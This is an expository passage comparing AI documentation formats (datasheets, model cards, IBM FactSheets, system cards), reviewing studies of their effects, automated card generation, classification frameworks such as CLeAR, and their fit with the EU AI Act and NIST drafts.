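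Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, offer a rare comparison that includes FactSheets. They drew up 43 ethical requirements, largely from published guidelines, and checked which ones each format covers. IBM's original FactSheet proposal covered 24 and the model card proposal 20. Only the FactSheet covered how developers keep a model accurate over time. Five real model cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 requirements between them, and five trending ones covered 11. In this small sample, the gap between the model card proposal and actual cards was larger than the gap between the two proposals. The researchers did not examine completed FactSheets, which might also cover fewer requirements than the proposal.

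### Effects on readers and writers

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether a better card attracts more users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, far less than the hours the healthcare team spent, but the employee did not have to interview readers or design a template.

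The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart. They compared downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within the three weeks after both uploads and affected the comparison models too. It is safer to conclude that a card may increase downloads, but the experiment was too small to settle it. Downloads are also an odd measure of success, because a card is partly meant to warn off the wrong users, so a good one could reduce downloads.

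Karen Boyd's study of datasheets comes closer to the original purpose. Her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), examined engineers' "ethical sensitivity", their tendency to notice, analyse and act on the social effects of their work. For a study published in 2021, she gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems, but gave only some of them a datasheet with it. According to course slides by Mishra (2021), all but one of those with a datasheet opened it. The engineers with a datasheet were more likely than the others to mention ethical problems as they worked, and relied heavily on it to work out the details.

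This is the most direct evidence for any of the three documents that reading one changes what people notice. But the group was small, and an engineer who mentions a problem during a study may not delay a product over it at work.

Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card, especially its ethical sections, while they are still writing code. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, people using the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns. This supports Gebru and colleagues' belief that writing a document can be useful in itself, though people needed a prompt at the right moment to do it.

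### Documents written by machines

Simple automation was already filling gaps in model cards in 2022. Of the 32,111 cards in Liang and colleagues' collection, 639 had a section on environmental impact. Of those sections, 542 appeared to come from tools that build a model and write part of its card, which leaves fewer than 100 written by people. Software is well suited to this job because it can measure the training run as it happens.

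Language models can now draft the whole document. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten of them write model cards and data cards (a similar document for datasets) from research papers alone. They compared the results with 2,541 reference cards, which other language models had compiled from the papers, the code and the Hugging Face pages. People checked samples of the reference cards.

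The best system, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.5 out of 5 for keeping to the facts in its model cards, as rated by other language models. But it left out 21% of the fields filled in the reference model cards and 30% of those filled in the reference data cards. Across all ten systems, coverage was good for technical details and poor for ethics and maintenance. Human writers neglect much the same subjects.

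Zhang and colleagues found that giving a model the code and web pages as well as the paper made almost no difference. They conclude that the models had trouble using information scattered through long documents. They tested small and medium-sized models, mostly from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably miss less. But if nobody recorded how they obtained consent or why they dropped 13 columns of data, even a stronger model can only leave the field blank or guess. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), many more sections came out empty when the system had no research paper to draw on.

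Zhang and colleagues therefore want people to review machine-written cards before anyone relies on them. The reviewer would need to know the model well, so in practice it would often be the model's developer. But most developers in IBM's 2019 sessions dismissed the question about bias as not applicable, so a developer may well approve a draft that leaves out bias.

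## How later surveys and frameworks grouped the documents

### How the first papers described one another

Hind and colleagues presented the FactSheet as building on documents for datasets. This may be why Mitchell and colleagues listed it with those documents, although IBM focused on the finished service. A later version of "Datasheets for Datasets" names model cards and FactSheets together.

*Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles* (ABOUT ML) was an early attempt to draw on all three. It is a project of Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. An appendix lists questions from six proposals, including a 2009 "nutrition label" for privacy. It includes about four pages of questions from the datasheet and twelve examples from the FactSheet. Partnership on AI suggested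 that it might later merge the common questions into a single list.

The appendix also shows why merging the three formats would be difficult. All three cover bias, but a datasheet records which groups are in the data and in what proportions, a model card reports test results by group, and a FactSheet states whether the service detects and corrects bias. A model trained on a well-balanced dataset can still do worse for one group. If the only bias question in a merged list were "Have you checked for bias?", a supplier could answer yes after doing just one of these checks.

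Alternatively, one of the FactSheet examples has the supplier name the datasets used for testing and link to their datasheets. The documents can then stay separate without repeating the same facts.

### Data, models and systems

A 2022 survey, Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*, sorts sixteen tools into three groups:

- data (seven tools, including datasheets, data statements and nutrition labels)
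- models and methods (four tools, including model cards)
- systems (five tools, including FactSheets and ABOUT ML)

A system here means models and datasets working together, often with ordinary software. This classification of FactSheets is consistent with IBM's first paper. Hugging Face warns that the groups overlap, and a quotation on the same page shows how. It comes from the proposal for "method cards", which guide engineers building models, and it describes both model cards and FactSheets as documents about existing models. The proposal compares these two to nutritional information about a cooked meal, and a method card to the recipe. Its description of FactSheets fits many of those IBM had written by 2020, which covered single models.

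In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society group, reviewed 37 proposed formats. They also classified datasheets under data, model cards under models and FactSheets under systems. Of the formats in their table, 16 deal only with data, three only with models, two with both, eight with systems, and eight with methods, tasks or processes. They add that a component may behave differently once a company builds it into a larger system, which was IBM's main reason for documenting services.

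The system card is a later document related to the FactSheet. Researchers at Meta proposed one in 2022 to explain how several models and other software work together, and used it to describe how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. Other AI companies have since used the name for reports that accompany new language models and focus on risks and safety tests. A system card and a FactSheet may cover the same product for different readers. Meta wanted its card to be clear to consumers and policymakers, whereas IBM's first FactSheets were for developers deciding whether to buy a service.

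### The CLeAR framework

*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) sets out four principles for documenting datasets, models and AI systems. Its thirteen authors include several inventors of the original formats, such as Hind, Margaret Mitchell (model cards), Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (datasheets) and Kasia Chmielinski (nutrition labels). The principles are meant to help an organisation choose or design a template, rather than to provide a new one. The paper also explains where the principles conflict with other goals.

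| Principle | Meaning | Competing goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Documents follow a common format | Customisation | Nutrition labels have standard questions, while FactSheets allow custom ones |
| Legible | The intended readers can understand the document | Completeness | Meta's system cards are easy to read but omit technical detail, while a full datasheet may be too detailed for a lay reader |
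| Actionable | Readers can use the document to make decisions | Privacy and trade secrets | A database of missing and murdered Indigenous people has only brief public documentation, out of respect for the families |
| Robust | The organisation keeps the document up to date | Time and money | The most useful parts of a model card, on bias, risks and limitations, are also the hardest to write |

The conflict between comparison and customisation affects FactSheets most directly. A nutrition label's fixed questions make datasets easier to compare, but some of the answers will be irrelevant to a particular dataset. The original FactSheets questionnaire was closer to the nutrition label. Since IBM adopted tailored templates in 2020, FactSheets have had the opposite problem, with more relevant answers that are harder to compare.

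Chmielinski and colleagues recommend a compromise in which every document covers a few basic facts, such as intended use, and the rest depends on the field. For a program that looks for cancer in medical scans, the main measure might be sensitivity, the share of real cancers it detects, because missing one is so harmful. Overall accuracy may be enough for a spam filter, since losing a genuine email can be as bad as letting spam through. Requiring the same measure for both would make them look comparable without helping anyone decide whether to use either one.

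They also recognise that different readers need different documents. A data scientist may want test results, a compliance officer may want the licence and the origin of the data, and a person affected by the system may want an account of its biases. An organisation can write separate versions or put a summary above the technical detail. This is more realistic than expecting a one- or two-page model card to serve seven audiences, but keeping everything current takes more work.

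The framework distinguishes between datasets, models and systems. It defines an AI system as one or more models, often combined with other software, and its appendix adapts Hugging Face's classification and places FactSheets under systems. But the four principles apply in the same way to all three, so they offer little help in deciding which kind of document a product needs. One passage also blurs the distinction by describing "data owners" writing custom questions for FactSheets.

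In 2018, Hind and colleagues wanted suppliers' declarations to be voluntary. By 2024, Hind and his co-authors were calling for documentation to be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. Owners could still withhold trade secrets, within limits set by regulation. The datasheet and FactSheet teams had disagreed about automating documentation, and Hind and his 2024 co-authors leave that question open. They expect automation to make documents easier to compare and to produce in large numbers, but perhaps harder to customise.

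### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often mention the three documents while introducing another one, and the new document's purpose affects how they describe the old ones. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form for bias mitigation methods, which developers use to make a model's results fairer. It describes datasheets as recording the biases in a dataset, model cards those in a model, and FactSheets those in an AI service. This keeps the subjects distinct but makes all three documents sound mainly about bias. A datasheet also covers funding and licences, for example, and a FactSheet covers security, as the paper acknowledges.

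They also point out that an AI service can consist of a single model. In that case, a model card and a FactSheet have nearly the same subject but differ in their questions. The FactSheet might still cover customer support for a security breach or drift monitoring, which depend on how the supplier runs the model.

*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats from the viewpoint of companies choosing between language models. It rates model cards and FactSheets "medium" for comparability, and datasheets and system cards "low". A "high" rating requires standardised numerical scoring, which the paper's own framework adds, so the scale favours that framework. The rating for FactSheets seems at odds with the view in the CLeAR paper that custom questions make them hard to compare. The two judgements are easier to reconcile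 if one refers to IBM's original questionnaire and the other to its later templates.

Yang and colleagues also criticise the earlier formats as static. This is a fair complaint about many published model cards, but not about the FactSheet proposal, which called for a new version whenever the service changed. Yang and colleagues themselves list FactSheets as covering the lifecycle in their table. Their criticism that FactSheets take more work to write and maintain is more convincing, because writers in IBM's healthcare study spent up to 24 hours on one model.

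The names can also mislead. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 27-question form for documenting evaluations, such as the benchmarks developers use to test language models. The researchers, who work at Meta, adapted the form from datasheets rather than from IBM's FactSheets, which they mention in one sentence as documents for enterprise AI systems. Datasheets are a sensible starting point because a benchmark usually includes a dataset, and its users need to know where the examples came from. An organisation that asks a supplier for "a factsheet" now has to explain which kind it means.

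Other recent accounts leave IBM's FactSheets out of their groupings. Zhang and colleagues describe model cards and data cards as together forming one documentation framework, with system cards as the next step. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper on extracting information about datasets, lists model cards alongside datasheets, data statements, data cards and nutrition labels. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gives model cards for models, and datasheets and data cards for datasets, as examples of documents for parts of the development process.

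*Knowledge Cards* (2026) includes FactSheets and credits them and system cards with extending documentation to trustworthiness and deployment risks. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* discusses IBM's method for writing FactSheets under the heading of model documentation. Researchers probably overlook FactSheets partly because so few are public, so the absence of FactSheets from a list of related work is poor evidence about how many companies use them.

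### Evidence about governance

Winecoff and Bogen examined 22 empirical studies, as well as the 37 formats, for evidence that documentation improves AI governance, meaning the rules and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. They identified four ways documentation might help: it could inform people who use a dataset, model or system, help teams work together, prompt developers to think about ethics, and improve development practices generally. They found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance.

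Boyd's experiment offers limited evidence that datasheets help. Engineers with a datasheet were more likely to mention ethical problems, but Winecoff and Bogen point out that many of those without one recognised similar problems when the researcher asked about them, and that both groups struggled to work out what to do. A reminder from a colleague might have had some of the same effect as the datasheet.

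The studies also help explain why documents fail. Writers get little credit for good documentation and sometimes copy text written about a different system. In one study, some non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose even with its documentation in front of them. In another, staff understood that racial identity is complex but had to record it in a few fixed categories because of business demands, and better documentation questions would not have given them the authority to change that decision.

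Missing facts matter more when the reader works for another company, because a customer who rents a model or service may not be able to ask its developers about a gap as a colleague could. This supports IBM's early focus on buyers, although much of the later research, including IBM's own studies, is about people who work in the same organisation.

The review cannot show which format works best. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance instead of collecting every study that met fixed criteria. They acknowledge that documents for data, models and systems may have different effects, and call for research that separates them. The original papers for the eight system formats in their table did not include studies of practitioners, and neither did the first papers on datasheets and model cards. They list IBM's 2019 interviews as a separate study, but not its later study of the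 healthcare organisation.

### Laws and official standards

Politicians have used the names loosely. Chmielinski and colleagues report that speakers at a US congressional hearing on AI in May 2023 repeatedly asked for "nutrition labels" or "fact sheets", whether for a dataset, a model or a whole system. The original nutrition label covered only datasets. For a lawmaker, the name matters less than who must write the document and what it must contain.

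A more precise draft standard comes from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published a "zero draft" on documenting AI datasets and models in September 2025. A zero draft is an early text intended as a starting point for standards bodies. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), which compares the draft with model cards on Hugging Face, describes one template for datasets and another for models. These correspond roughly to the datasheet and the model card. A company could follow both templates and still say little about how its finished service combines several models.

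The EU AI Act comes closer to the FactSheet's original subject. Its documentation rules for high-risk AI systems cover a system's purpose, interactions with other products, design, data, tests, risk management and the plan for monitoring it after sale. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, argue that none of the earlier formats fully meets these requirements. They find that the formats give too little detail about software versions, deployment and human oversight, among other things. *PASTA* (2026) similarly criticises existing templates for emphasising technical capabilities more than legal obligations.

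This criticism is reasonable but limited, because the founding papers appeared years before the Act and IBM's questions already covered retraining, monitoring and human supervision. The larger problem is that a regulator needs certain answers whether or not the supplier wants to give them, while a FactSheet allows the answer "Proprietary" and, since 2020, has let each organisation choose its questions.

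### Linked documents or a single family

The documents are worth considering together mainly because each depends on facts recorded in the others. Lucaj and colleagues apply this idea in a design with separate templates for data, models and applications. An application's document refers to those for its models and datasets, so the people responsible for each part can maintain its document themselves. They cite FactSheets as a basis for both the model and application templates, which reflects how IBM's format had come to cover both.

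Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly from industry, about the design. Eight raised the problem of duplicated information, so the researchers colour-coded the parts of the application template that should come from the other two templates. Seven worried that covering the whole lifecycle would overwhelm someone responsible for only one task. So even linked documents need someone to decide which facts belong in each, and to update the links when a model or dataset changes.

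Grouping the formats too closely can also distort a comparison. When Puhlfürß and colleagues compared the ethical requirements covered by FactSheets and model cards, they included only those that apply to models. This left out requirements that matter only for a whole system, such as accessibility, and they also excluded dataset documents. Their count is useful for improving model cards, but it omits some of the areas where a FactSheet might differ most. The totals also don't show that only the FactSheet covers how people can see, correct or delete their data, while only the model card asks for recommendations to help users reduce risks.

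Lucaj and colleagues give the example of an online clothing shop that wants to recommend sizes from customers' photographs. The document for a dataset that the shop uses to check fairness shows that most of the customers in it have light skin. The document for the model that traces customers' outlines reports that it works about equally well across skin tones and genders but slightly less well for some body shapes. Later steps could magnify this small difference, so the shop should test the whole system. Lucaj and colleagues do not provide an application document for the size recommender, because they test that template on a construction-safety system instead. A customer reading the other two documents would know that the recommended size might be wrong for some body shapes, but not how often.
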